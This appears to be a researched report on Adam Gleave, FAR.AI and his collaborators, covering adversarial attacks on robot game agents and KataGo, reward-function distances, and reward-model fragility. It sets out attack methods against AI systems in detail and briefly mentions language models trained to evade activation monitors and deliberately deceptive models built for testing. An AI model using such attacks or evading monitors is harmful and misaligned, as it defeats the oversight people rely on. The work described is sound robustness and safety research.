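# Adam Gleave's influence through the researchers he supervised and worked with

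## Who Adam Gleave is and how Gleave's research teams work

Adam Gleave is an AI safety researcher and the chief executive of FAR.AI, a nonprofit research institute that started in Berkeley, California. AI safety is the study of how to keep AI systems, including ones far more capable than today's, from doing serious harm. Gleave's main subject is adversarial robustness, which is how well a system holds up when someone is searching for inputs that make it fail. Gleave has worked closely with three groups of researchers: students at the University of California, Berkeley, a team that beat superhuman Go programs, and the FAR.AI staff who now test language models. Much of their work looks alike, but it is harder to tell whether the similarity came from Gleave, from the other researchers, or from the field they share. This section starts with Gleave's career and the early study that the later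 work most resembles.

### From Berkeley to FAR.AI

Gleave studied computer science at Cambridge and spent most of a year at a quantitative hedge fund before starting a PhD at Berkeley in 2017 under Stuart Russell. Russell leads the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a Berkeley group that works on making AI systems act on human preferences. Gleave interned twice at the AI company DeepMind during the PhD. In a CV, Gleave describes working with Jan Leike from May to October 2019 on a way of comparing reward functions, which give an agent's actions the scores it learns to maximise. In the first months of 2021, Gleave worked with Geoffrey Irving on estimating the uncertainty in learned rewards for language models. Gleave's thesis, *Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning*, followed in 2022.

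Much of the later work responds to a complaint Gleave was already making by the middle of the PhD. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Adam Gleave* (2019), Gleave said that the best game-playing systems of the day were superhuman in narrow domains but "very much lacking in robustness", and that the field had become nearly obsessed with flashy results at the expense of careful engineering. But Gleave saw only about a 10% chance that AI safety was as hard as the most pessimistic researchers believed, and a 20 to 30% chance that the problem would more or less solve itself. The remaining probability went to cases in between, where extra work might matter.

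FAR.AI began as the Fund for Alignment Research, a rather different organisation from what it is now. Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy was supporting FAR by October 2021, and an early grant of $425,800 went towards four engineers whom Ethan Perez, a language-model researcher, would hire and supervise. In July 2022 Gleave posted the public announcement, *Introducing the Fund for Alignment Research*. It named four leaders, Perez, Gleave, Scott Emmons and Claudia Shi, all of them PhD students or recent PhD graduates. They offered "a technical team as a service", in which FAR would recruit, train and manage engineers to work for safety researchers who had ideas but no means of hiring. The service would be free at first.

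According to that month's job advertisement, *Operations Manager* (2022), FAR had only six full-time-equivalent staff, many of them junior, and four core partners, the same four people who led it. Karl Berzins, whom FAR.AI now lists as co-founder alongside Gleave, does not appear in the announcement. The openings in the announcement included work on finding vulnerabilities in "narrowly superhuman systems, such as KataGo", the Go program that Gleave and colleagues beat later that year.

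By March 2024 Gleave was describing FAR.AI as an organisation that did its own research. In The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Exploitable by Default*, Gleave argued that the big AI companies were working on a narrow set of safety methods for current models, while universities explored more widely but could rarely get beyond a toy prototype. Neither suited projects that needed a few engineers for a year and a modest amount of computing, so FAR.AI would develop these until a company picked the idea up. Eighteen months later, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Full-Stack AI Safety*, Gleave no longer trusted that companies would do so. Gleave said that organisations develop an idea for someone else to take over and "the baton just gets dropped", so FAR.AI had also moved into large-scale engineering, conferences and policy.

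Testing is now a large part of this work. FAR.AI's red team attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses before others do. It tests models for OpenAI before release and for the EU AI Office afterwards, according to the August 2026 biography in AI Frontiers' *Adam Gleave*. The staff page, *Meet the people behind FAR.AI*, listed about forty people in July 2026, twenty of them in technical roles. Gleave was the only one of the four leaders from 2022 still on the staff, and Shi was listed as an outside collaborator.

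### Students, staff and co-authors

"Mentee" is a loose word for the people around Gleave, because it runs together three relations in which influence would work differently.

Gleave's CV lists fourteen students whom Gleave supervised. They were usually starting their research careers and working on problems Gleave had helped choose. Employees of FAR.AI work to an agenda that Gleave sets as chief executive, but may have already formed their research habits before they joined. Co-authors at other institutions worked with Gleave only on the paper, and may well have taught Gleave more than they learned.

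None of the six people whose names come up most often in connection with Gleave is among the fourteen students.

| Researcher | Relation to Gleave | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Tony Wang | Co-author, with a PhD supervisor elsewhere | Joint papers 2023–2024 |
| Kellin Pelrine | Co-author, with a PhD supervisor elsewhere; FAR.AI staff | Joint papers from 2023; on staff July 2026 |
| Tom Tseng | FAR.AI staff | Joint papers from 2023; on staff July 2026 |
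| Mohammad Taufeeque | FAR.AI staff | Joint papers from 2022; on staff July 2026 |
| Ian McKenzie | Former FAR.AI staff | Joint paper 2024; not on staff July 2026 |
| Chris Cundy | FAR.AI staff | Joint paper 2025; on staff July 2026 |

These groups overlap a little. Two of the students, Pedro Freire and Lev McKinney, later became research engineers at FAR.AI, and another, Neel Kant, co-authored the study that set the pattern for much of the work that followed.

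### The 2020 study of adversarial policies

Most early research on adversarial attacks was about image classifiers. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Gleave (2023) gave the standard example near the start of a lecture. A classifier labels a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence, but after a faint pattern of noise, computed to increase the classifier's error, is added, it labels the image "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. Other researchers had applied the same method to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximise a reward. They added noise to whatever the agent saw. Gleave thought this was the wrong threat to study, and told Filan (2020), host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, that anyone who can write arbitrary noise into a robot's sensors has much easier ways of breaking the robot.

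So Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, gave the attacker less power. (The paper, written with Cody Wild, Kant, Sergey Levine and Russell, appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2020.) Their attacker is another player in the same game. It cannot change the victim's inputs directly and can only affect what the victim sees by moving its own body. They called the result an adversarial policy, meaning an agent trained only to make one particular opponent fail, with no need to play well in general.

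The games were contests between simulated robots. In one, a runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it. Another is a penalty shoot-out, and the other two are sumo bouts, one between humanoids and one between four-legged "ants". The victims were networks that a team at OpenAI had already trained by self-play and published. Each had practised against old versions of its opponent for between 680 million and 1.36 billion time steps. Self-play ought to produce a robust player, since the opponent is always trying to win.

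The method rests on freezing the victim. In a two-player game the next state depends on the current state $s$ and on both players' actions, which gives a transition rule $T(s, a_\alpha, a_\nu)$, with $\alpha$ for the attacker and $\nu$ for the victim. If the victim has stopped learning, its action is just a random draw from a fixed distribution, $a_\nu \sim \pi_\nu(\cdot \mid s)$, and from the attacker's side the victim becomes part of the physics:

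$$T_\alpha(s, a_\alpha) = T(s, a_\alpha, a_\nu), \qquad a_\nu \sim \pi_\nu(\cdot \mid s)$$

With the victim frozen, the attacker has an ordinary one-player problem, and a standard learning algorithm can search for the policy that earns the most reward over time. The algorithm needs unlimited games against the victim but never has access to its weights. Freezing is a fair assumption for many deployed systems, because engineers in safety-critical fields validate a model and then leave it unchanged. It also puts the victim at a disadvantage, and Gleave admitted to Filan to having "a bit of sympathy", because an opponent who could give Gleave amnesia after every game of chess would also eventually find some reliably stupid move.

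Each attacker trained for 20 million steps, which took about eight hours on four processor cores and was under 3% of the training its victim had received. Gleave had not expected it to work. The attacker got a reward only at the end of each game, and an untrained player moving at random hardly ever beats a competent opponent, so there seemed to be nothing to learn from. By Gleave's account, Michael Dennis was stubborn enough to keep trying, and the founding result of Gleave's style owes a good deal to Dennis persisting despite Gleave's doubts.

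The adversarial blocker won the running game 86% of the time, compared with 47% for the normal opponent, without ever standing up. It fell to the ground and lay in a contorted heap, and the runner fell over without being touched. The adversarial goalkeeper also wriggled on the floor and made no attempt at the ball. In humanoid sumo, a player who falls loses at once, so the attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of bouts. The kneeling attacker won only 62% and 45% of bouts against two other victims, less often than ordinary opponents did. The attack mostly failed among the ants.

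Opponents that moved at random, or not at all, won 30 to 50% of the time in the penalty shoot-out but less than 1% in the running game and in sumo, so strange behaviour alone was not enough to beat the victims in those two games. Gleave and colleagues also tested whether the adversary was winning by blocking well. They blindfolded the runner by replacing its view of the opponent with a fixed, typical starting position, and left the rest of the network unchanged. The blindfolded runner beat the adversary 99% of the time, which shows that the adversary had been winning through what the runner saw of it. Against the normal blocker, the blindfolded runner did worse, as expected, and the blocker's win rate rose from 47% to 78%.

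They then tried to defend against the attack with adversarial training, which means training a model further on attacks that have worked against it. The adversary's win rate dropped to around 10%. But a runner trained only against the adversary lost its ability to handle a normal opponent, and when the team trained new adversaries against the hardened runners, these won at least as often as the old one had, by lying down where the runner would trip over them. This was some progress, because the attacker now had to make contact rather than only confuse the runner. *Defending against Adversarial Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, a follow-up on the same game, describes alternating rounds of defence and attack in which new tricks kept appearing, including an adversary that does the splits.

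The 86% deserves some caution because it comes from a single victim network and the best of five attackers. The team also never reported the reverse shoot-out, with an adversarial kicker, which Gleave thought would be harder because a kicker still has to score. The victims date from 2017 and were small even then, and Gleave told Filan that they were "not about to win the World Cup". In 2020 it was an open question whether the attack would work on a system that had beaten top humans and that looked several moves ahead before acting. Gleave guessed that looking ahead would make the attack much harder. The Go team later investigated this question. Other groups have also kept working on the robot version. For example, *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), on attacks that use large language models, cites *Adversarial Policies*.

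### Five working habits

This study follows five practices that Gleave has kept to or argued for since: choosing a strong system as the target, searching for its worst case, testing any defence with an attack designed to beat it, measuring the resources each side needs, and releasing the code. Gleave invented none of them, and some would be stronger evidence of Gleave's influence than others if they appeared in a colleague's work. Testing defences with attacks designed to beat them is close to a rule among people who study adversarial examples, so a colleague could have learned it elsewhere. Choosing strong targets and carefully measuring each side's resources seem to be rarer. FAR.AI's research agenda, *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), said that little robustness research dealt with highly capable systems under realistic threats, and that nobody had yet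 worked out quantitative scaling laws for robustness.

Gleave's teams chose strong targets because a weak system's failure proves very little. The 2020 team attacked OpenAI's networks instead of training their own victims because, as Gleave told Filan, "no one can say we did something wrong in our training". The 2023 agenda gives a similar reason for the move to Go. Programs for zero-sum games are designed entirely to resist an opponent, and the Go programs also search ahead, so Gleave's team expected them to be unusually hard to exploit.

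Looking for a system's worst case is different from measuring its average performance, and Gleave has complained that people treat it as purely a security matter. The OpenAI team had evaluated their robots well by the standards of the field and still missed the flaw. Gleave concluded that engineers cannot simply imagine how a system will fail and need an automated search, like fuzz testing, in which programmers run software on large numbers of generated inputs. Robustness also matters for AI safety in particular because many plans for aligning a powerful system rely on a helper model to score or check it. Training the system to score well with the helper is in effect a search for inputs that fool the helper, even without a human attacker. This argument, which the 2023 agenda sets out at length, connects Gleave's interest in robustness to the research on reward functions at CHAI.

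An adaptive attack is one designed by someone who has studied the defence. *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, shows why such attacks matter. A defence published at a top security conference kept 92% accuracy on clean images and seemed to confuse the usual attack, which follows the direction that should increase the model's error. The speaker reversed the direction by changing one character in the code, and accuracy under attack fell to 5%. Gleave wants FAR.AI's own ideas to be tested in the same way. *Full-Stack AI Safety* describes a plan for a method of reducing deception in language models, which included deliberately training very deceptive models to try to break the method. Schmidt Sciences' *Adam Gleave* describes a similar fellowship project, in which researchers build models with hidden behaviours and then develop tools to find them.

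For years Gleave came close to thinking that defence is hopeless, though this habit does not require that view. The 2023 agenda gave a 35% chance that adversarial robustness is never solved, and only a 20% chance that it is solved before AI transforms the world. By July 2026, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Gleave had changed position on one important case, in which a language model gives someone long, detailed help with a harmful project. Gleave said of this case that "it seems like it's defense dominant with the right technologies", because the attacker has to keep the model cooperating over thousands of words without any monitor noticing.

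How much an attack requires matters because nearly every system can be broken. The 3% figure from 2020 was a first attempt to measure this, and the 2023 agenda generalized it by proposing to plot robustness and capability against scale and compare the slopes. If robustness rises more slowly than capability, the gap widens as systems grow, and if it rises faster, defenders gain an advantage over time. FAR.AI's recent tests of chatbot safeguards still report a price per successful attack.

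Gleave and colleagues put their code on GitHub, and they chose fairly simple robot games partly so that others could rerun them. Gleave has also helped to maintain Stable Baselines and *imitation*, free software libraries of standard learning algorithms with more than 10,000 GitHub stars in total. Gleave and colleagues used the Stable Baselines version of their learning algorithm to train the attackers in the 2020 study. FAR.AI has continued to release tools, and the publications on its page for *Adam Gleave* include a public dataset of clearly harmful questions for testing safeguards and an open-source toolkit for measuring what a model can do once someone has removed its safeguards.

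## The students supervised at CHAI and their work on reward functions

Gleave's CV lists fifteen papers that at least one of the fourteen students co-wrote. Ten are about learning, comparing or checking reward functions, and three are about attacks on game-playing agents or defences against them, so the 2020 study is not typical of the students' work.

For most real tasks, nobody can write down a reward function that captures what people want, so engineers fit one to data. The data may be an expert's demonstrations or a person's choices between pairs of short clips of behaviour. A reward function learned this way can be badly wrong, and often nobody notices until an agent has trained on it. Much of the students' work aimed to catch these errors earlier.

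### Different rewards, same behaviour

The usual way to check a learned reward function was to train an agent on it and watch what the agent did. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, pointed out that this can mislead in two ways. The agent may do badly because its training failed, even though the reward was fine, or it may do well even though the reward is wrong. Suppose a user prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent correctly chooses A, so the mistake stays hidden until A is unavailable and the agent chooses C, the outcome the user likes least.

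Comparing the two reward functions number by number does not work either, because very different numbers can produce the same behaviour. One cause is potential shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell analysed in 1999. Give every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and change the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and arriving in $s'$ as follows:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

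Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The agent gains a state's potential on entering it and loses it on leaving. Over a long run, these gains and losses cancel except for the potential of the starting state, which the agent cannot affect.

One example has three states, A (the start), B and C (the goal), with $\gamma = 0.5$. The original reward is 18 for moving from B to C and 0 for any other move. The potentials are $\Phi(A) = 2$, $\Phi(B) = 10$ and $\Phi(C) = 0$.

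| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at A | 0 | 0 + 1 − 2 = −1 |
| A to B | 0 | 0 + 5 − 2 = 3 |
| B to C | 18 | 18 + 0 − 10 = 8 |
| Stay at C | 0 | 0 |

An agent that goes straight to the goal and stays there collects 0 + ½ × 18 = 9 under the original reward and 3 + ½ × 8 = 7 under the shaped one. If it first waits a step at A, it collects 4.5 under the original reward and 2.5 under the shaped one. If it never leaves A, it collects 0 and −2. Shaping lowers the total for every plan by exactly 2, the potential of A, so the best plan is the same under both rewards.

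### Measuring the distance with EPIC

Gleave, Michael Dennis, Shane Legg, Russell and Jan Leike developed Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), a distance between reward functions that ignores shaping. None of the fourteen students worked on it, but several later built on it.

The first step removes the shaping by replacing each reward with a standard version:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

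The capital letters inside the brackets stand for states and actions drawn at random. The formula starts with the reward for a move and adds $\gamma$ times the average reward for leaving the state where the move ends. It then subtracts the average reward for leaving the state where the move began, and $\gamma$ times the average reward over all moves.

In the example, suppose all nine pairs of states are equally likely, including moves the agent can never make. Under the original reward, the averages for leaving A, B and C are 0, 6 and 0, and the overall average is 2. Under the shaped reward, the averages are 0, −2 and 2, and the overall average is 0. The reward for moving from A to B then becomes 0 + 3 − 0 − 1 = 2 under the original reward and 3 − 1 − 0 − 0 = 2 under the shaped one. The reward for moving from B to C becomes 11 under both.

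The second step compares what is left. EPIC samples many moves, computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two standardised rewards across them, and turns it into a distance:

$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

Equivalent rewards are at distance 0 and opposite ones at distance 1. Correlation ignores scale, so doubling every reward does not change the distance. This is right because doubling does not change the best behaviour either.

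Gleave and colleagues proved that a small EPIC distance limits regret, the reward an agent loses by perfectly optimising the wrong function. The limit holds even in an environment where actions have different effects, as long as the sampled moves cover those the agents will make. They tested this in a maze where a point has to get round a wall. Agents trained on two learned rewards, at distances of about 0.04 and 0.07 from the true one, did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward, even after the team moved the wall. Agents trained on two other learned rewards, at distances of 0.57 and 0.78, failed.

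They also built a reward function, Mirage, to make their own method fail. It matches the true reward everywhere except near one spot far from the goal, where it gives a higher reward than the goal does. Mirage was only 0.017 from the true reward when they measured the distance on a randomly acting agent's moves. That was closer than any of the learned rewards, yet agents trained on Mirage did about as badly as the worst of the others. The distance rose to 0.40 only when the team mixed random moves with an expert's. As in the robot study, Gleave was looking for ways to make a system fail, though here the system was a measuring tool rather than a game-player.

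Other researchers have since used EPIC. For example, *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) applies it to rewards from a model trained on images and text.

### The students' correction

The most thorough criticism of EPIC came from two of Gleave's students, Joar Skalse and Erik Jenner, with Gleave as a co-author. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) first objects to the way the 2020 paper measured regret, which it says "fails to capture what we care about in practice". The 2020 paper's upper bound on regret grows with the size of the rewards, which can be huge even where the best and worst policies earn almost the same. A one-point loss that matters little when policies range over a thousand points is a total failure when they range over one, and a small EPIC distance does not rule out such a failure.

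Their other objection was that EPIC counts some differences between reward functions that have no effect on behaviour. Suppose an action leads to either of two states with equal probability. A reward of 4 for reaching one and 0 for the other has the same expected value as a reward of 2 for each, so no policy does better under one reward function than the other. EPIC can still assign the two functions a nonzero distance.

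STARC (for Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances that removes this difference as well as shaping. One version uses $V(s)$, the total reward that some fixed policy, such as acting at random, can expect from state $s$:

$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S') - V(s) + \gamma V(S')\big]$$

Averaging over the possible next states $S'$ removes the effect of redistributing reward among them, and the $V$ terms cancel the shaping. STARC then rescales the results and measures the distance between them. Skalse and colleagues proved that this distance gives both upper and lower bounds on the worst possible regret, now measured as a share of the range between the best and worst policies. Any other measure with both bounds can differ from STARC only by constant factors. On 49,152 pairs of random rewards in small artificial environments, STARC's correlation with actual regret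 was 0.856, compared with 0.778 for EPIC.

STARC's drawback is that it depends on how actions work in one particular environment, while EPIC was meant for cases where nobody knows yet which environment the agent will end up in. Some such drawback was unavoidable. The 2020 paper had already noted that no distance can put a lower bound on regret in every environment, because all policies do equally well where actions have no effect. STARC is also harder to estimate in larger tasks. In a simulated robot-arm task, the estimated distance between two equivalent rewards was 0.90 instead of 0, although the ranking of the four rewards tested was right.

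### What data can reveal about a reward

A distance is useful for judging a learned reward, but it does not show how good one could ever be. Skalse studied this limit with another of the students, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022; presented at the conference ICML in 2023) assumes unlimited data. For each kind of data, it identifies which changes to the reward would leave the data unchanged, since no learning method could detect them. The data are good enough for a given use if all the undetectable changes are harmless for that use.

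Demonstrations by a perfect expert show only which actions are best and leave much uncertain about how much better they are. Demonstrations by an expert who makes mistakes, but makes worse mistakes less often, provide more information. They determine the reward function except for shaping and the redistribution of reward that STARC removes.

Comparisons can reveal even more, and the person's mistakes help here too. In the standard model, someone choosing between two clips picks the better one about 73% of the time when it is worth one point more, and 88% when it is worth two points more. The error rate therefore shows how much better that clip is, whereas flawless choices would show only which clip is better. With enough noisy comparisons between clips of any length, the only rewards left unknown are those for impossible moves. This result depends heavily on people making mistakes in just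 the way the model assumes, which real people probably don't do.

Most of this ambiguity is harmless when finding the best policy in the environment where the data came from. It becomes a problem when someone learns a reward in a simulator and uses it in the real world. If an action has different effects there, the learned reward for it could have almost any expected value, no matter how much demonstration data is available. EPIC's guarantee carries over to new environments, but only for a reward already known to be close to the true one, and demonstrations alone cannot establish that.

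### The fragility study

Among the students' reward papers, the closest to the robustness work is a set of experiments by Lev McKinney and Yawen Duan, two CHAI interns. When researchers learn a reward from comparisons, they usually train the reward model and an agent together. The agent produces clips, a judge compares them, the reward model adjusts, and the agent trains again. The researchers then report how well that agent performs.

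In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023), McKinney, Krueger and colleagues froze the finished reward model and trained a second agent on it from scratch. They called the first agent the sampler and the second the relearner. The judge was a program that had access to the true reward, so they could score both agents against that reward.

One set of experiments used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. Every run used 2,000 comparisons, and the team varied only how long the sampler trained between rounds, from 1 million to 8 million steps in total. For each setting, they learned ten reward models and trained five relearners on each. Longer training improved the samplers but made the relearners worse. They thought this was probably because a well-trained sampler produces almost only clips of good running, so the reward model is trained on little of a beginner's stumbling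 and gives a beginner poor guidance.

The other main experiment, which was simple enough to inspect, put an agent in a 20-by-20 grid with two rooms and rewarded it for staying in the inner one. The samplers rarely left the inner room, so the reward model had little data about the outer room and sometimes gave squares there higher values than any inside. Some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, earning almost no reward. When the team averaged five reward models, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler, because averaging smoothed out the falsely high values.

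Like the adversary in the 2020 study, the relearner trains against a frozen network and ends up in situations where the network is wrong. But the frozen networks in this study were small models in simple environments, and longer sampler training did not cause the same damage in a smaller grid. McKinney and colleagues said it was unclear whether their remedies would work at a larger scale.

The paper credits Gleave with the initial ideas and with feedback on the experiments. Borja Ibarz and colleagues, including Gleave's later DeepMind collaborators Leike and Irving, had already used the test in a 2018 paper, where it took up half a page. The maze experiment with EPIC, where the two worst reward models had trained alongside agents that did well, had also given a hint. The test has since spread a little. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses it to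 check corrected reward functions. These mostly passed, but in a glucose-monitoring task performance got worse when the new agent trained for much longer.

### A defence and a code library

Pavel Czempin worked on a problem the 2020 study had left open: how to train a victim that new adversaries could not beat. In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, Czempin and Gleave (2022) suspected that earlier victims had met too few kinds of opponent. They trained victims in a laser-tag game against populations of up to 80 opponents, then trained new adversaries against those victims. With the largest population, an adversary needed almost twice as much training to start winning as it did against an ordinary victim. But the defender needed 81 times the computing, and adversaries that kept training eventually won on average. Czempin and Gleave tested the defence with new attacks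 and measured how much training each side needed, both of which are habits of Gleave's. The games were much simpler than the robot contests.

Many of the students also worked on shared code. The paper *imitation* (Gleave, Taufeeque and colleagues, 2022) describes a library of seven algorithms for learning from demonstrations or comparisons, with automated tests that cover 98% of the code. Jenner wrote the first version of the library's method for learning from comparisons. McKinney and Duan contributed code and used the library to run their fragility experiments. Taufeeque and Tseng of FAR.AI also worked on the library.

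### Where the students went

For most of the students, the latest known position comes from Gleave's CV, which dates from about 2024, so some have probably moved on.

| Student | Joint work with Gleave | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Joar Skalse | STARC; what data reveal about rewards | Postdoctoral researcher, King's College London (2026) |
| Erik Jenner | STARC; *imitation* | Research scientist, Google DeepMind (from February 2025) |
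| Aaron Tucker | Inferring rewards in video games | Technical lead, FAR.AI (2026) |
| Lev McKinney | Fragility study | Research engineer, FAR.AI (about 2024) |
| Pedro Freire | Test environments for reward learning | Research engineer, FAR.AI (about 2024) |
| Yawen Duan | Fragility study; attack on Go programs | Master's student, Cambridge (about 2024) |
| Matthew Farrugia-Roberts | What data reveal about rewards | Master's student, Melbourne (about 2024) |
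| Lauro Langosco | Equilibria in reinforcement learning | PhD student, Cambridge (about 2024) |
| Eric Michaud | Interpreting learned rewards | PhD student in physics, MIT (about 2024) |
| Oliver Richardson | No joint paper on the CV | PhD student, Cornell (about 2024) |
| Neel Kant | 2020 study of adversarial policies | Research staff, NVIDIA (about 2024) |
| Pavel Czempin | Population-based defence | Still Gleave's student (about 2024) |
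| Sergei Volodin, Leo Richter | No joint paper on the CV | None given |

Jenner's later work looks most like Gleave's. According to the Future of Life Institute, Jenner first worked at CHAI on interpreting reward models and on the theory of reward functions. His profile on the website of MATS, a research training programme, describes a later focus on AI control, which aims to keep AI systems from doing harm even if they try to. This work includes stress-testing monitors that read a model's internal activations. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Gupta and Jenner in which language models learned to evade such monitors when trained to do so.

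This is an attack designed to beat a particular defence, but it is weak evidence of Gleave's influence. Jenner's papers with Gleave were mostly theory, Russell supervised Jenner's PhD, and AI control researchers routinely test their monitors this way.

Skalse stayed with theory instead of moving to attacks on strong systems. According to King's College London, Skalse has since completed an Oxford doctorate in 2025, run a start-up called Deducto for a period, and taken up the present research post. A 2025 paper listed in ML Anthology's *Skalse, Joar Max Viktor* has the phrase "low training error does not guarantee low regret" in its title, a concern close to the one behind the fragility study. In *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, Skalse aims to give the whole field a mature theoretical foundation. Skalse was already an established safety researcher before working with Gleave,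 and Skalse's own list of highlights includes both STARC and *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a well-known 2019 paper on AI systems that develop goals of their own.

Tucker, McKinney and Freire all went to work at FAR.AI, but only Tucker appears in *Meet the people behind FAR.AI*. Tucker also worked on FAR.AI's study of how robustness changes with language model size. Work done under Gleave is weak evidence that researchers carried Gleave's habits elsewhere. Duan is the only one of the fourteen who worked on both reward functions and the attack against the Go programs.

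## The team that beat superhuman Go programs

The Go project began when Michael Dennis, a co-author of the 2020 robot study, constructed a board position that fooled KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. Duan investigated the position and ran some of the first experiments. The team presented its attack at the ICML conference in 2023, in a paper with eleven authors. Tony Wang, a PhD student at MIT, was the first author, and Gleave managed the project and wrote the core of the paper.

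KataGo was a much harder target than the simulated robots. As Tseng noted in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023), KataGo is stronger than AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016. KataGo also looks ahead before it moves.

### Searching for KataGo's mistakes

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. The empty points next to a group of connected stones are its liberties, and the opponent captures the group and removes it from the board by filling the last one.

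KataGo picks its moves with a neural network and a search. For any position, the network gives a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. The search uses these to explore likely continuations, and KataGo generally plays better the more positions it visits. The team estimated that 128 visits per move were enough for superhuman play, while in serious matches the program uses millions.

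As in the robot study, the team froze the victim and trained an attacker against it. The new attacker had more access than the old one, because it could run KataGo's network on any position, though it could not see the network's weights. Wang designed a search that exploits this access. An ordinary Go search assumes that the opponent will look for good replies, so it does not count on a blunder. Wang's search uses KataGo's own network to predict the reply. From a position $x$, it explores next:

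$$\begin{cases} \arg\max_c \; \bar V(c) + \alpha\,\hat\pi(c \mid x)\,\dfrac{\sqrt{N(x)-1}}{1+N(c)} & \text{if the attacker is to move} \\[2ex] \text{a random draw from } \pi_\nu(\cdot \mid x) & \text{if KataGo is to move} \end{cases}$$

Here $c$ is a position one move after $x$, and $\bar V(c)$ is the average estimated result of the continuations explored from $c$. The probability $\hat\pi(c \mid x)$ comes from the attacker's own network. $N$ counts the positions explored so far in which the attacker is to move or the game has ended, so the second term is larger for promising moves that the search has hardly tried. The constant $\alpha$ sets the weight of that term. On KataGo's turns, the search draws a move from $\pi_\nu$, the probabilities that KataGo's network gives.

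This is a perfect model of KataGo playing without search, but it underestimates KataGo's strength when KataGo does search. The team also tried simulating KataGo's search on each of its turns, which found some winning moves the first method had missed but took too much computation for routine use.

At Gleave's suggestion, the attacker started by playing against an early, weak KataGo network with no search and moved on to harder versions as it began to win. It learned only from its own moves, because learning from both players' moves would have taught it to imitate KataGo.

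### The argument over scoring

Wang, Gleave and colleagues described the first successful attacker in *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs* (2022). It won more than 99% of its games when KataGo used no search, and more than 80% when KataGo used enough search to be nearly superhuman. The way it won annoyed many Go players.

The attacker fenced off one corner and left stones scattered over the rest of the board, where KataGo was far ahead. KataGo passed, the attacker passed too, and the game ended. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, explains the result under Tromp-Taylor rules, a standard scoring system for computer Go. The attacker got points for its corner because there were no enemy stones in it, while KataGo got nothing for its much larger territory because the attacker's stray stones were still there.

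Human players would agree that the stray stones were dead, remove them and call KataGo the winner. In a Reddit discussion started by xutw21, a 6-dan player called the work "completely worthless research". Kellin Pelrine, another strong amateur, was politer but suspected that it was "not an attack on the model so much as on the documentation".

Gleave replied that KataGo had trained under these scoring rules and that its network receives the rules as an input. The team had also switched off the options that make KataGo pass early to please human opponents. In training, KataGo did not have to capture stray stones in some territory, but only where the opponent could not break in even if KataGo passed on every turn. The territory in the disputed games was not that secure. After working through the definition with Gleave, Pelrine accepted that there was "something more than just an exploit against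 the rules", and he co-authored the next version. A critic in the LessWrong discussion *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs* withdrew the same objection after checking the definition.

The objection about search was stronger. With more search, KataGo detected that passing would lose and stopped doing it. David Wu, KataGo's creator, thought the research was good overall but disputed the phrase "near-superhuman". Wu argued that a small amount of search might be enough for ordinary positions, but that there was no reason to expect it to be enough for positions this strange. Wu also asked whether training on such positions would make KataGo broadly robust, or whether a slightly updated attacker would beat it again.

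### The ring that KataGo misjudges

Nora Belrose wrote a simple defence that stopped KataGo from passing while it still had useful moves. The old attacker lost every test game against it. The team then repeated the training against the defended program, and the new attacker found a weakness unrelated to passing or scoring.

The new attacker first makes a small group inside KataGo's area. KataGo surrounds it, and the surrounding stones join up into a ring. The attacker slowly surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo usually has many chances to save the ring with moves that even a player with a few months' experience might find, but it plays elsewhere. Its network typically puts its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

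This cyclic attack won all 1,048 test games against the defended KataGo playing without search. Against the ordinary program, it won 97% of games at 4,096 visits per move, far more than KataGo needs to be superhuman. At ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer, the attack still won 72% of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, a much larger share than in the robot study. The attacker was otherwise poor at Go, losing to a novice on the team and playing at about beginner level in more than 2,300 public games.

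Gleave's 2020 guess that looking ahead would make the attack harder was therefore partly right. The team took ten positions where KataGo had made a losing move with 1,600 visits. Searching with 500,000 visits, KataGo found a winning move in eight of them. But an attacker trained against deeper searches learned to set its traps further ahead, so the last chance to save the ring came about eight moves before the capture instead of six. In five positions from games against a stronger search, KataGo still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

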